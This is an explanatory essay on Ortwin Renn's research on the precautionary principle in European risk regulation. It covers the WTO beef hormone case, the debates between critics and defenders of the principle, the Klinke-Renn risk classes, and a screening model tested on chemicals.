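# Ortwin Renn on the precautionary principle and risk regulation in Europe

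## The European dispute over precaution

Ortwin Renn is a German sociologist who studies how societies assess and regulate risk. Much of his work concerns the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act against a possible serious harm before there is conclusive evidence of it. From April 2001 to March 2003 Renn, then at the University of Stuttgart, worked on a project about how European regulators should apply the principle, funded by the European Commission, the EU's executive. His German team included Andreas Klinke and Marion Dreyer. Andrew Stirling and Patrick van Zwanenberg joined from the University of Sussex, and the chemist Ulrich Müller-Herold from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. *The precautionary principle* (Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold, 2004) set out the regulatory model that the project produced, and *Precautionary Risk Regulation in European Governance*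 (Klinke, Dreyer and colleagues, 2006) presented it in a journal. By then the dispute over precaution was decades old and had already cost European exporters a good deal of money.

### From German law to EU law

The precautionary principle emerged in German law in the 1970s and entered EU law with the Maastricht Treaty, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015). The treaty mentioned it only once, in the title on the environment, and did not define it. Vese (2020), in *Managing the Pandemic*, credits the European Court of Justice with making it a general principle of EU law, notably through judgments about health. In one of these, a 1998 ruling on BSE (mad cow disease), the court held that where the existence or extent of a health risk is uncertain, EU institutions may protect people without waiting until the risk becomes fully apparent. David Gee reprints the passage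 in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*.

The American political scientist David Vogel compared four decades of decisions on both sides of the Atlantic and found that the Americans were often more precautionary until the mid-1980s. Vogel (2003), in *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States*, notes that US regulators banned the pesticide DDT while Britain, France and Germany only restricted it, and that Congress legislated for catalytic converters in new cars in 1970, nineteen years before the EU. The positions later reversed, as Europeans came to doubt that scientific experts could reliably spot dangers in time and American officials grew wary of precaution, partly because some of their own restrictions had turned out to be needless.

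### Hormones in beef

The best-known conflict between the two approaches concerned growth hormones in cattle. In directives of 1981 and 1988, the EU banned the use of certain hormones to speed the animals' growth, and it barred imports of meat from treated animals. The United States and Canada challenged the import ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country may choose as high a level of protection as it likes, but it must base its measures on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient. A country may then act provisionally, provided that it looks for more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The EU did not invoke this exception but argued that the ban met the ordinary rules when read in light of the precautionary principle.

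In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument. It declined to decide whether the principle had become part of general international law, and held that in any case the principle could not override the duty to assess risks. But the EU won several points. The Appellate Body found that an assessment need not quantify the risk, that it may draw on more than laboratory science, and that a government may in good faith follow a minority of qualified scientists.

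The ban failed because the evidence for it addressed a hazard rather than a risk. A hazard is a capacity to cause harm, while a risk also takes in how likely and how large the harm is. The EU's cancer studies showed that the hormones, or the classes they belong to, could cause cancer, but did not examine the residues left in meat from treated cattle. The studies that did examine this use concluded that it was safe, most of them assuming that farmers followed good practice.

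One scientist at the hearings, Dr Lucier, dissented. Lucier said that about 110,000 of every million women in North America and Europe would get breast cancer, and that eating hormone-treated meat would cause one of those cases. The Appellate Body calculated that this could mean up to 371 cases among the EU's 371 million people, although Lucier's rate applied only to women. It then set the estimate aside because Lucier had not based it on research on hormone residues in meat.

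For one hormone, MGA, there was almost no evidence. The United States and Canada declined to submit the assessments they knew of, saying the material was confidential. The EU lost on MGA too, because without an assessment the ban had no basis. People usually recommend precaution when little is known, but here the lack of evidence counted against the side that had been cautious. The EU was partly at fault, because it had chosen not to use the provision written for such cases.

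The EU kept the ban, and the United States retaliated. In July 1999 it put duties of 100% on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, the arbitrators' estimate of the annual harm to American exports, according to *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, a history by the US trade representative's office (USTR). The EU amended the ban in 2003. Five years later a mixed WTO ruling allowed both the ban and the sanctions to continue, the Congressional Research Service reports. The two sides then agreed to a truce. Under a memorandum that USTR (2009) announced, the EU opened a duty-free quota for hormone-free beef, at first 20,000 tons a year and 45,000 from the fourth year. A decade later the Commission agreed in principle to reserve 35,000 tonnes of it for American producers, as the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2019), noted.

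### The Commission's guidelines

EU governments had asked the Commission for guidelines on precaution in April 1999, three months before the American duties. The Commission responded with its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which defended the EU's right to choose its own level of protection. The Commission also wanted to stop governments from using the principle as "a disguised form of protectionism", a concern that the beef dispute had made hard to avoid.

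The precautionary principle applies only when someone has identified potentially dangerous effects and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, has failed to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Regulators should therefore attempt an ordinary risk assessment before they decide: identify the hazard, work out how the effect depends on the dose, estimate who is exposed, and from these derive the likelihood and severity of harm. If they lack the data to complete the assessment, the missing proof does not justify inaction, but it does not compel action either. The Commission allowed that doing nothing, funding research or informing the public could each be the right response.

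Any measure must then be proportionate to the chosen level of protection. Regulators should not aim at zero risk, and should consider milder options such as provisional limits or tighter controls, though sometimes only a ban is enough. They may not discriminate between comparable situations, wherever a product comes from. The measure should be consistent with those already taken in similar fields where the data are complete. They must examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, taking public acceptability into account and giving health more weight than money. They must review the measure as the science develops, keeping it only while the data remain inconclusive and the risk too high for society to accept. In some cases they may require the producer to supply the missing evidence, as drug and pesticide makers already do, but the Commission refused to make that a general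 rule.

These constraints govern how a regulator acts but give much less guidance on when to act. The Commission called the choice of an acceptable risk "eminently political" and set no threshold for how strong a suspicion must be or how grave the feared harm. To address this, Renn and his colleagues wanted to tie the principle to measurable conditions, so that two regulators who faced the same threat would treat it the same way.

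### The case against precaution

The principle's critics doubted that any guidelines could fix it. The most prominent included the Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone, the American legal scholar Frank Cross, and John Graham, who oversaw federal regulation at the White House under George W. Bush. They defended risk-based regulation, in which officials set priorities and limits by the estimated probability and extent of damage. They argued that because money and attention are limited, officials need such estimates to direct both to where they will prevent the most harm.

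Critics argue that without the estimate, regulators have no standard for how much suspicion is enough, and rules become arbitrary. Luján and Todt (2011), who map the controversy in *Precaution* without taking a side, concede that people can use the principle equally well to justify regulating a technology or leaving it alone. A minister who wants to protect domestic farmers can then look for a reason to suspect imports. The importer has no sure way to rebut the suspicion because, as Vogel points out, it is often impossible to prove that a product has done no harm.

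A further objection concerns the dangers that regulation itself creates. After the FDA, the American drug regulator, had come close to approving thalidomide, Congress tightened the rules for new medicines in 1962. Britain introduced nearly four times as many new medicines as the United States in the 1960s. When American government auditors tracked fourteen significant new drugs, thirteen had been on sale in Europe for years before Americans could get them. Vogel tells this as a story about relative strictness, but it serves the critics well. People who suffer for want of a drug are much harder to count than people whom a drug injures, and a regulator who looks only at the dangers of the product will miss them. (The same caution had kept thalidomide off the American market, so the episode does not all point one way.)

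The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew a paradox from this. If every option carries some danger, including doing nothing, then a principle that forbids dangerous options forbids all of them. Vese accepts this objection to a "strong" version of the principle, which demands regulation whenever harm is possible, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. The paradox mostly does not apply to the Commission's version, which requires regulators to compare action with inaction, but the complaint about arbitrariness still applies.

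### The case for precaution

Advocates of precaution reply with historical evidence, as Gee does in drawing on 34 case studies that the European Environment Agency published in two volumes. Most of the cases describe early warnings followed by late action. Research and public argument over smoking and lung cancer, for example, went on for more than forty years, from the 1940s to the 1980s, before governments applied what scientists had learned. Gee estimates that delays across all the cases led to millions of deaths and cases of disease worldwide.

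Leaded petrol is the most instructive of them. Senior public health scientists warned against it in 1925. From then until the 1970s, the industry, which had the most to lose from evidence of harm, controlled almost all research into the fuel's effects. This is a problem for advocates of risk-based regulation, who tend to assume that evidence will accumulate if regulators are patient. Neglect can also limit the evidence, without any bad intent. Over two decades the EU budgeted €28.5 billion for research on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and by Gee's figures about 3% of it went to studying their potential hazards.

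Gee also distinguishes two standards of proof. Scientists are trained to avoid false positives, such as announcing a link between a chemical and a disease when none exists, so they require very strong evidence before accepting a cause. Regulators must also worry about false negatives, such as leaving a harmful product on sale. Gee argues that when the harm may be grave or irreversible, weaker evidence should be enough to justify a restriction, with the strength required depending on the case and on the consequences of acting or not acting.

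A collection of late lessons has an obvious weakness as evidence because its editors mostly chose hazards that had turned out to be real, and warnings that came to nothing should also be counted. The agency did examine 88 alleged false alarms, and Gee interprets their histories as supporting precaution. But a review of disputed alarms cannot show how often early warnings prove right.

Gee's list also includes the European hormone ban, as one of five examples of timely precaution that illustrate the principle's value. The Appellate Body had found that the scientific evidence before it did not reasonably support the ban. Both could be right, because the Appellate Body was judging whether particular studies warranted a particular measure, while Gee is asking what a prudent government does when researchers may be looking in the wrong place.

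### Four meanings of precaution

Part of the dispute comes from the different meanings of "precaution". Stirling (2016) complains that even academics who write about precaution often pay little attention to the form it takes in a given setting. In *Risk Governance, Precaution, and Policy Making*, the slides for a 2013 talk in Tokyo, Renn distinguished four meanings.

The original German concept of precaution applies to known risks and has nothing to do with uncertainty. The law sets a level of risk at which the authorities must intervene, and below it is a residual risk that people have to live with. Precaution covers the range between the two, where officials have discretion to reduce the risk further. They might, for instance, ask a factory that already meets its emission limit to fit a better filter.

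Precaution can also mean cautious assessment, in which scientists use the pessimistic end of a confidence interval or divide a dose by a safety factor. If rats show no effect at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a factor of 100 sets the limit for people at 0.1. According to Renn, all risk professionals agree that this is prudent. In the Communication, the Commission expressly distinguished this caution from the precautionary principle, which it reserved for decision-makers.

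In the third sense, precaution is an extra degree of safety against ignorance. Regulators keep their decisions reversible because they may have overlooked something that no confidence interval covers. Renn identifies the EU's version with this meaning, on which Europeans and Americans disagree. He lists the EU's methods as more research, containment and strict monitoring, limited by proportionality and by strong social or economic interests.

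The last meaning is extra risk reduction in the face of controversy, which Renn's slide describes bluntly as "appeasement policy". A government tightens a limit because people are angry, whatever the toxicologists have found. The critics' charge of arbitrariness fits this sense far better than it fits the third, and much of the transatlantic argument makes more sense if one side had the fourth meaning in mind and the other the third. Renn does not treat the charge as settled, though. Arbitrariness and unpredictability head his own list of open questions about precaution. (Klinke and colleagues had also distinguished four concepts of precautionary policy in 2006, but a shared number does not make them the same four.)

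### What makes a threat hard to regulate

Renn and colleagues name four features of a threat that can make a routine assessment inadequate: seriousness, complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity. Renn matches different features to different strategies, which can be risk-based, precaution-based or discursive (built on public deliberation).

Seriousness is the inherent capacity of a substance or activity to do grave harm, judged by properties such as persistence or toxicity. A chemical that does not break down, builds up in living tissue and causes cancer in animals is serious even if no one is known to have been harmed. Where good data exist, a statistic such as the death rate from rail accidents can also be used to judge seriousness.

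They use "complexity" to mean difficulty in tracing and measuring the links between many possible causes and a harm. The causes may amplify or cancel one another, and the effect may follow years later. FoodNavigator's *Managing risk, the best approach for Europe?* (2003), a report of a talk at the European Parliament, gives Renn's examples: infectious diseases and industrial plants that hold hazardous materials. Such cases can be modeled successfully, but the models have to be elaborate.

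Uncertainty is a lack of confidence in the estimated link between cause and effect, and it ranges from measurement error to ignorance. It can arise because individuals react differently to the same dose, results in animals may not apply to people, and some processes are random. Renn's examples are BSE and new epidemics. Renn and colleagues hold that regulators can no longer use risk assessment that relies on probabilities when uncertainty is high.

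Ambiguity is legitimate disagreement over what agreed facts mean or whether a risk is acceptable. Renn's usual example is genetic engineering, but Lucier's estimate illustrates it more clearly. Two people could accept that hormone-treated beef causes one case of breast cancer per million women, and one might find this negligible while the other wanted the meat taken off sale. More research on residues would not settle their disagreement. Ambiguity often accompanies complexity and uncertainty, but Renn and colleagues point out that quite simple and almost certain risks can also cause it.

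## Where Renn places precaution among risk-based and discursive strategies

In *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002), Klinke and Renn argued that regulators should meet complexity with a risk-based strategy, uncertainty with precaution and ambiguity with discourse. Precaution is therefore limited to uncertainty, and a minister who invokes it has to point to gaps in the science. Public anger alone is a reason to start a discussion, not to tighten a limit. What Renn called "appeasement policy" in his Tokyo slides would no longer count as precaution.

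The scheme began in the 1998 annual report of the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which advises the federal government. Renn was a member of the council and Klinke an associate researcher. Klinke and Renn (1999) report in *Prometheus Unbound* that they were mainly responsible for the scheme.

### The three strategies

Under the risk-based strategy, officials estimate the probability and the size of the damage from each threat and give priority to the threats for which the product of the two is largest. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of bursting and killing 5,000 people, while a factory has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an explosion that kills ten. The dam's expected toll is 0.5 deaths a year and the factory's is 0.1, so the dam comes first. Officials can also give extra weight to disasters, which many people fear more than the same number of deaths spread over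 small accidents. They then set limits, reduce the damage an accident could do and prepare for emergencies. This strategy works for complex threats as long as scientists understand the causes well enough to make these estimates.

If the numbers are mostly guesswork, so is the ranking based on them, and Klinke and Renn consider the method counterproductive. The precaution-based strategy aims to keep any mistake small and correctable while scientists learn more, using tools that don't require knowing the dose at which harm begins. Regulators confine the activity in space and time, for instance by licensing a crop in one region for five years, and monitor it closely. They may also require firms to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable or to use the best available control technology.

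Klinke and Renn reserve precaution mainly for ignorance and for processes that nobody can predict. They leave some uncertainty to the risk-based strategy, such as differences in how people react to a dose, because statisticians can describe that variation.

The discursive strategy aims for a shared judgment about which risks are acceptable, or at least a decision that the losers regard as fair. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, give the example of pesticide residues in food, which most analysts consider an extremely small danger, though many people demand strict rules. Its tools are structured deliberation with affected groups and citizens, public information and efforts to build trust.

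### Nine criteria and six classes

Klinke and Renn judge a risk by nine criteria. Two are the familiar ones, extent of damage and probability. The others are:

- incertitude, an overall measure of the remaining uncertainty
- ubiquity, or how widely the damage would spread
- persistence, or how long it would last
- reversibility, or whether anyone could restore the earlier state
- delay between the cause and the damage
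- violation of equity, when some people take the benefits and others bear the risk
- potential for mobilization, meaning the conflict and distress that the risk is likely to provoke

Few risks are extreme on every criterion. Klinke and Renn grouped risks with similar extremes into six classes named after figures from Greek myth. Two of these are Damocles, who dined under a sword that hung by a thread, and Cassandra, whose fellow Trojans ignored her correct prophecies.

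| Class | Pattern | Examples | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Very large possible damage, very low probability | Nuclear power, large chemical plants, dams | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Large and fairly well-known damage, probability largely unknown | Earthquakes, floods, the appearance of AIDS | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both unknown | Sudden climate shifts, some genetic engineering in farming | Precaution-based |
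| Pandora's box | Widespread, lasting and irreversible change, not yet clearly linked to particular damage | Long-lived organic pollutants | Precaution-based |
| Cassandra | Damage and probability both high and fairly well known, but long delayed | Gradual climate change, loss of species | Discursive |
| Medusa | Little danger according to most experts, great public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive |

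The classes fit the three difficulties only loosely. The probability of a Cyclops risk is largely unknown, which sounds like a case for precaution, but Klinke and Renn recommend finding the probability out. That is sensible for floods, which leave records, and less so for a disease that has only just appeared. Cassandra is odder. If damage and probability are both high and well known, there may be little legitimate disagreement to settle. People are ignoring a distant danger, and the point of discourse here is to make them take it seriously. (The scheme also leaves out car accidents and other small accidents that add up to many victims.)

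Most real risks need a mixture of strategies because their difficulties tend to occur together. For example, complexity that science cannot resolve turns into uncertainty. Climate change appears in the table twice, with gradual warming as a Cassandra risk and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet as a Pythia risk, although the same emissions contribute to both. A government therefore has to persuade voters to care about the damage scientists expect and also guard against damage they cannot estimate.

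### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops show how the sorting is meant to work. In Klinke and Renn's 2002 account, experts advising the German government disagreed about how uncertain the risks were until they were asked to separate the components of uncertainty. They may have been using "uncertain" to mean different things. For example, one expert could correctly call the risk well understood after measuring how far pollen travels on windy and calm days, while another could correctly call it wholly uncertain because of possible effects on soil life that nobody has looked for.

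Each component also suggests its own response. Variation in pollen drift is a risk-based problem, so regulators can set a distance between fields. Unexamined effects on soil call for small releases and monitoring. Neither measure would have ended the public quarrel, which was about values. Keeping pollen in the field does not address people's objections to companies owning seeds or to altering nature in this way.

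This anecdote comes from the people who devised the scheme, and evidence from Britain complicates it. In the late 1990s, researchers asked individual experts who advised the British government on modified crops to rate six ways of farming, from organic methods to modified crops under voluntary controls. Stirling (2009), in *Ciencia, precaución y evaluación de riesgos*, a Spanish translation of a 2007 article, shows that their ratings differed markedly, although their committees usually gave the government a single recommendation. To compare the options, the experts had to decide how much weight to give ecological, economic and social harms. Experts therefore bring values into their advice too, and a regulator cannot assume that ambiguity exists only among the public.

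### Which uncertain threat comes first

Klinke and Renn admit a serious problem with the precaution-based strategy. If a regulator faces twenty uncertain threats and has money to deal with only three, it cannot choose by uncertainty alone, because the most uncertain threat may be trivial. The usual measure of severity, probability times damage, is unavailable for these threats.

Their 2002 answer is to use ubiquity, persistence and irreversibility as stand-ins for severity. Total damage is roughly the number of people exposed, times the years of exposure, times the harm per person per year. Regulators may know a good deal about the first two figures even if they know nothing about the third. If one chemical will reach 100 million people for 50 years and another will reach one million for five, the first involves 1,000 times as much exposure. The second should take priority only if it does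 more than 1,000 times as much harm per person per year. Irreversibility matters because it prevents regulators from cutting the exposure short if they later discover harm.

Klinke and Renn define ubiquity and persistence as the spread and duration of the damage, but regulators are assumed not to know these. The two criteria can serve as stand-ins only if regulators apply them to the substance, asking how long it lasts, how widely people will use it and whether anyone could recall it.

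Read this way, these warning signs would have revealed some real dangers. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, recommends similar signs and cites MTBE, a petrol additive that seemed harmless. MTBE moves easily through groundwater and breaks down slowly there. Chemists could establish both facts without knowing whether it made anyone ill.

But stand-ins such as reach and duration can miss a grave danger to a few people. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, describes a London drug trial of March 2006 in which six healthy volunteers received an antibody called TGN1412 at almost the same time. All six became critically ill, and one spent about three months in hospital. A single dose in six people would rank near the bottom on both measures. Window glass would rank near the top, because it is everywhere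 and lasts for centuries, so regulators still need some reason to suspect harm before they start ranking.

In their 2004 paper, Renn and colleagues proposed that regulators ask the main stakeholders to agree on a safety margin, meaning how much extra protection they would pay for to avoid a possible catastrophe. This has the advantage of bringing together those who would bear the cost and those who would bear the harm, and it rightly treats the choice as a matter of judgment.

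Setting a margin requires a starting point, but under real ignorance there may be no known harmless dose to which toxicologists could apply a safety factor. Stakeholders can then bargain only over money or containment. A company already selling the product may also gain by refusing to agree. Groups in Stuttgart and Lyon could also settle on different margins for the same chemical, which is a problem for scholars who wanted regulators to treat the same threat consistently.

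Agreeing on a margin for one chemical also does not settle whether regulators should deal with that chemical or a new crop first. The 2004 answer and the stand-ins would therefore work better in sequence than as alternatives. Regulators could use the stand-ins to choose which cases to look at first, then follow the 2004 answer and ask stakeholders how much protection each deserves.

### The EMBO Reports debate

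In April 2007, the journal *EMBO Reports* published a debate on whether precaution can guide decisions at all. *Precaution and analysis* (Renn, 2007) introduced the debate. Peterson, a philosopher then at Cambridge, attacked the precautionary principle, and Stirling defended it.

Peterson argues that the precautionary principle is either empty or irrational. It is empty if its advocates praise a core idea without stating an exact rule, and any exact rule they state will conflict with three basic requirements of rational choice. To show this, Peterson uses a rule meant to be the minimum any advocate could accept: if two acts could have equally bad fatal outcomes, the act less likely to have one is better.

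Two imaginary drugs show the conflict. One kills one patient in 1,000 and gives the rest a headache. The other gives survivors a fever, which is worse than a headache. If both drugs killed equally often, the fever drug would be the worse choice, because it does no better in any case and worse in most. Decision theorists call this dominance. Another requirement, which Peterson calls Archimedes, is that some reduction in deaths would exactly make up for the fevers. Suppose the two drugs are equally good when the fever drug kills one patient in 1,100. It then kills fewer people than the headache drug, so under the precautionary rule it is strictly better. The remaining requirement is a consistent ranking, in which the fever drug cannot be both equal to the headache drug and strictly better than it.

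The proof validly refutes the rule that even the smallest reduction in deaths outweighs any number of fevers. But few people in the European dispute held that rule, and the Commission's requirement of proportionality already excludes it.

The charge that precaution is empty is harder to answer. Stirling replies that it was meant as a general principle, not a decision rule. Under this principle, officials should give health and the environment the benefit of the doubt and look beyond conventional risk assessment when they study a threat. Demanding an exact rule is a mistake, he argues, because no method can supply one under real uncertainty. This defence is fair, but it implies that a minister cannot use precaution alone to decide whether to license a crop. Klinke and Renn's criteria fill part of this gap, but their trouble with priorities shows that much of it remains.

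In practice, Peterson's position is closer to Klinke and Renn's than the titles suggest. Peterson accepts precaution as a guide to belief, meaning that people who assess a risk should prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. In the TGN1412 trial, this would have led the doctors to expect a bad reaction and treat the volunteers one at a time. Klinke and Renn's precaution-based strategy would have led to the same procedure, since it limits exposure and leaves time to stop. Peterson also warns that precaution would prohibit most clinical trials, which is true of a rule against all poorly understood dangers but not of a strategy that allows such dangers on a small scale.

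Sunstein's objection, that precaution creates risks of its own, applies even to modest measures. Refiners adopted MTBE, for example, partly to replace the lead in petrol. Stirling answers that precaution applies equally to every option, including doing nothing, and that it is illegitimate to use it against one option while sparing the alternatives. This removes the bias but leaves regulators with doubts about every option, so they need a way to compare those doubts in order to choose. The stand-ins help if regulators apply them to the substitute as well as to the product it replaces, and they would have counted against MTBE.

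### Whether a probability is always available

Peterson describes precaution as a principle for people who are "unwilling" to assign numerical probabilities. Many decision theorists think anyone can assign them. In their view, a probability is a degree of belief, and a person's choices between bets reveal it. A regulator who knows almost nothing about a new chemical can still say whether she would rather bet on its harming someone or on drawing the one red ball from an urn of a hundred balls. If these theorists are right, officials can always calculate expected damage, and there is no separate set of cases for precaution to cover.

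Stirling counters by quoting the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, that probability does not exist. The quotation is badly chosen, because de Finetti would still have told the regulator to assign probabilities. He was a leading advocate of probability as degree of belief, and meant that there are no probabilities in the world for such beliefs to match.

Stirling argues more convincingly that people can make subjective judgments, but under uncertainty several different judgments are equally reasonable, which a single figure doesn't show. Stirling cites 63 detailed studies of the risks and costs of generating electricity. Individual studies gave precise-looking results, but the ranges across all of them overlapped so much that they could support several different rankings of the energy sources.

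Whether disagreement about the probability of harm matters depends on the decision. Suppose a restriction costs €10 million and would prevent a possible loss of €1 billion. It is worth the money if the chance of the loss is above 1%. If reasonable experts put the chance anywhere between 2% and 20%, they should all support the restriction even though their estimates differ widely. If their estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, the answer depends on whom the minister believes. Averaging the two extremes gives about 5%, which favours acting, but the minister ought to know that the experts behind that average disagree about what to do.

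A probability is always available, but that does not make precaution redundant. A number that would change completely with a different choice of expert is a poor basis for an irreversible decision. Klinke and Renn are more moderate than Stirling on this point, since they leave measurable variation to ordinary risk assessment.

### Risks that change category

The Dutch scholars De Vries, Verhoeven and Boeckhout (2011) later argued in *Taming uncertainty* that Renn's classifications are unreliable guides because a risk may move from one category to another. For example, scientists may know almost nothing about a new disease at first but later measure its death rate accurately.

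Klinke and Renn had expected movement of this kind. Their 1999 paper discusses how risks change, and they hoped that research and regulation would move threats towards safer categories. Officials can also reclassify a risk when the evidence changes. Disagreement over how to classify a risk at a given time is harder to deal with, as the case of electromagnetic fields shows. Klinke and Renn made them the typical Medusa risk because most experts thought the damage low. Van Asselt and van Bree (2011), in *Uncertainty, precaution and risk governance*, describe a paper by van Dijk and colleagues that calls the health effects considerably uncertain because some relevant scientists and stakeholders think so. The choice of label largely determines the policy, since Klinke and Renn's leads to public discussion, while van Dijk and colleagues' would lead to precaution.

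Van Asselt and van Bree prefer to treat precaution as an obligation to "take uncertainty seriously in all stages", from how officials frame a problem to how they regulate it. In the same journal issue, Renn and van Asselt proposed three principles for governing risk (communication and inclusion, integration, and reflection), which also apply at every stage. This approach avoids false precision, but a regulator who bans a product and one who licenses it can both say that they took uncertainty seriously. Peterson's charge of emptiness therefore fits this version better than it fits the six classes. In the Tokyo slides of 2013, Renn still divided risks into simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous.

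### Where Stirling and Renn differ

Stirling and Renn wrote about precaution together, but they disagree about what it covers. Stirling classifies situations by whether the probabilities are known and whether people agree on how to describe the outcomes. Uncertainty means that only the probabilities are unknown, ambiguity that only the outcomes are disputed, and ignorance that both problems are present. Stirling treats precaution as a response to all three. Renn counts ignorance as a form of uncertainty and uses discourse, not precaution, to deal with ambiguity. Stirling's precaution therefore covers a dispute over whether cheaper food justifies a loss of farmland birds, while Renn would leave that dispute to discourse.

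Renn and Stirling also differ on when precaution begins. The three strategies in the 2002 article are ways of managing a risk, and Renn calls the European version of precaution "management based" in his slides. Stirling says precaution must also shape how a threat is studied, for instance by making assessors independent of vested interests and having them examine a product's claimed benefits and its alternatives. Part of his argument is that established industries are best placed to decide which questions regulators ask. He sees precaution as a way to make those choices more democratic, while Renn is more worried about arbitrary decisions.

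Renn's narrower definition fits the Commission's guidelines better, since they too make scientific uncertainty a condition. It also gives an exporter something definite to contest. But it makes it easy for a government to wait until scientists have finished studying a modified crop before asking citizens what they object to, so the scientists may spend years on allergies when citizens are worried about the crop's effect on birds.

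## The 2006 model and its test on chemicals

Renn and Stirling had to combine their different views of precaution in a single regulatory model during the EU-funded project of 2001 to 2003. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the team promised to develop a framework that would make the use of the principle specific and predictable, test the framework on chemicals, and hold four workshops with the main stakeholders. The team would then put the framework into scientific and legal terms that EU policymakers could use. Elizabeth Fisher, a legal scholar based in Britain, worked with the sociologists and chemists.

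According to the abstract of the 2006 article by Klinke and colleagues, the model's three stages are screening, appraisal and management. A further function, "design, development and oversight", is meant to keep the process sound when circumstances change. The 2004 paper by Renn and colleagues describes the same structure in more detail, including the screening questions, the rules on who takes part and the results of the chemicals test.

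### Four questions and five routes

Screening is a quick sorting of threats before anyone studies them in depth. Officials ask four questions in order:

1. Is the threat definitely serious? Signs include persistence, wide spread and a tendency to cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction.
2. Is it scientifically uncertain? Officials check whether the theory is sound, whether the product or process is new in some important way, and whether the models and data are good enough. One failure rules out the usual calculation of probabilities.
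3. Is it complex or large in scale? Several causes may add up, or the number of people exposed, the possible damage or the delay may exceed a set threshold.
4. Is it ambiguous? People may fear a catastrophe, institutions may be in conflict, the burdens may fall unfairly, or the news media may be amplifying the alarm.

Each answer leads to a different kind of appraisal, with its own participants.

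| Result of screening | Route | Who takes part | What they deliberate about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely serious | Presumption of prevention | Regulators, and affected groups if someone seeks an exemption | Whether anything justifies an exemption |
| Scientifically uncertain | Precautionary appraisal | Regulators, outside experts and stakeholder groups | How much protection to pay for when the danger is unclear ("reflective" discourse) |
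| Complex or large | Extended risk assessment | Regulators and independent specialists from several disciplines | The best estimate of the facts ("epistemological") |
| Ambiguous | Discursive process | Regulators, experts, stakeholders and affected citizens | Which values and interests should count ("participatory") |
| None of these | Standard risk assessment | Agency staff | The cheapest way to reach a set level of safety ("instrumental") |

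Renn later drew the last four routes as an escalator in the Tokyo slides. Staff handle simple risks alone. For complex risks, they are joined by experts who disagree about facts. For uncertain risks, industry and other affected groups also take part, and they must also weigh the risk. For ambiguous risks, the public joins as well, and there are conflicts over norms.

For complex threats, Renn and colleagues recommend the Delphi process, in which experts give separate estimates and revise them after seeing one another's. For ambiguous threats they recommend value-tree analysis, in which each group sets out what it cares about and breaks this down into measurable criteria before scientists collect any data. A citizen worried about farmland birds could therefore get birds included in the study of a modified crop at the start, instead of waiting until the work on allergies was finished.

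That only happens if the crop is put before citizens. Its risks are both uncertain and ambiguous, and an official who stopped at the first question answered "yes" would send it to precautionary appraisal, which involves stakeholder groups but not necessarily the wider public. Renn and colleagues deal with this by letting officials send different aspects of a threat down several routes at once, or move it to another route if a new difficulty emerges. The order of the questions therefore matters less than their diagram suggests, although each extra route adds work.

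### What precaution decides

The team uses the precautionary principle to govern screening. Officials must check how serious and uncertain a threat is before they choose how to study it. Precautionary appraisal is only one of the five routes, and it does not commit anyone to a ban.

Precautionary appraisal is broader than a conventional assessment. Participants examine the product's whole life cycle, its claimed benefits and the alternatives to it, and ask how easily people could reverse or adapt each option. Those who want to go ahead bear the burden of persuasion. The Commission refused to make this a general rule in its guidelines.

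In the management stage, officials weigh the findings against social and economic concerns, compare possible measures and choose one that is proportionate and does not discriminate. After a precautionary appraisal, they may choose anything from a ban to unrestricted use. The presumption in favour of prevention applies only to threats that are both serious and certain. Even then, officials may make an exception because of an overwhelming benefit, a danger that the ban itself would create, or a practical limit on control.

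The EU lost its case on the hormone MGA because it had no assessment of it. Under the model, MGA would have gone to precautionary appraisal, and its makers would have had a strong reason to release the assessments that the United States and Canada kept confidential. The EU would also have had to study the benefits and alternatives before choosing a ban.

The arrangement gives Stirling a form of precaution that shapes how people study a threat. Renn's preferred tools, such as containment and the best available control technology, appear later in the paper as ways to manage uncertain threats. The team also argues there that possible irreversible harm calls for more protection than a strict comparison of costs and benefits would justify. So precautionary appraisal leaves the outcome open in principle but leans towards restriction.

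The presumption of prevention could conflict with WTO rules. Renn and colleagues wanted the model to be consistent with trade law, and related screening to the WTO's concept of risk assessment, which can be qualitative. But a substance can count as definitely serious because of its hazards alone. If the EU banned an import because it causes cancer in animals, without studying the doses people receive, it would repeat the mistake that lost it the beef case.

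### Two filters for chemicals

To test whether screening could work in practice, the team built two filters for organic chemicals. Each filter grades a chemical as low, medium or high on two properties and gives it a colour. A chemical is red if one grade is high and the other is medium or high. It is yellow if both are medium, or if one is high and the other low. All other chemicals are green.

The Pandora filter, named after Pandora's box in Greek myth, screens for chemicals that survive long enough to travel around the globe. It uses a chemical's half-life in the environment as a whole and its range, the typical distance a molecule travels before it breaks down. The bioaccumulation filter screens for chemicals that build up in animals. It combines half-life with a measure of how much more readily the chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat, than in water.

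| Filter and property | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandora: half-life | Under 9 days | 9 to 50 days | Over 50 days |
| Pandora: range | Under 340 km | 340 to 8,600 km | Over 8,600 km |
| Bioaccumulation: half-life | Under 9 days | 9 to 243 days | Over 243 days |
| Bioaccumulation: preference for octanol over water | Under about 6 times | About 6 to 20,000 times | Over about 20,000 times |

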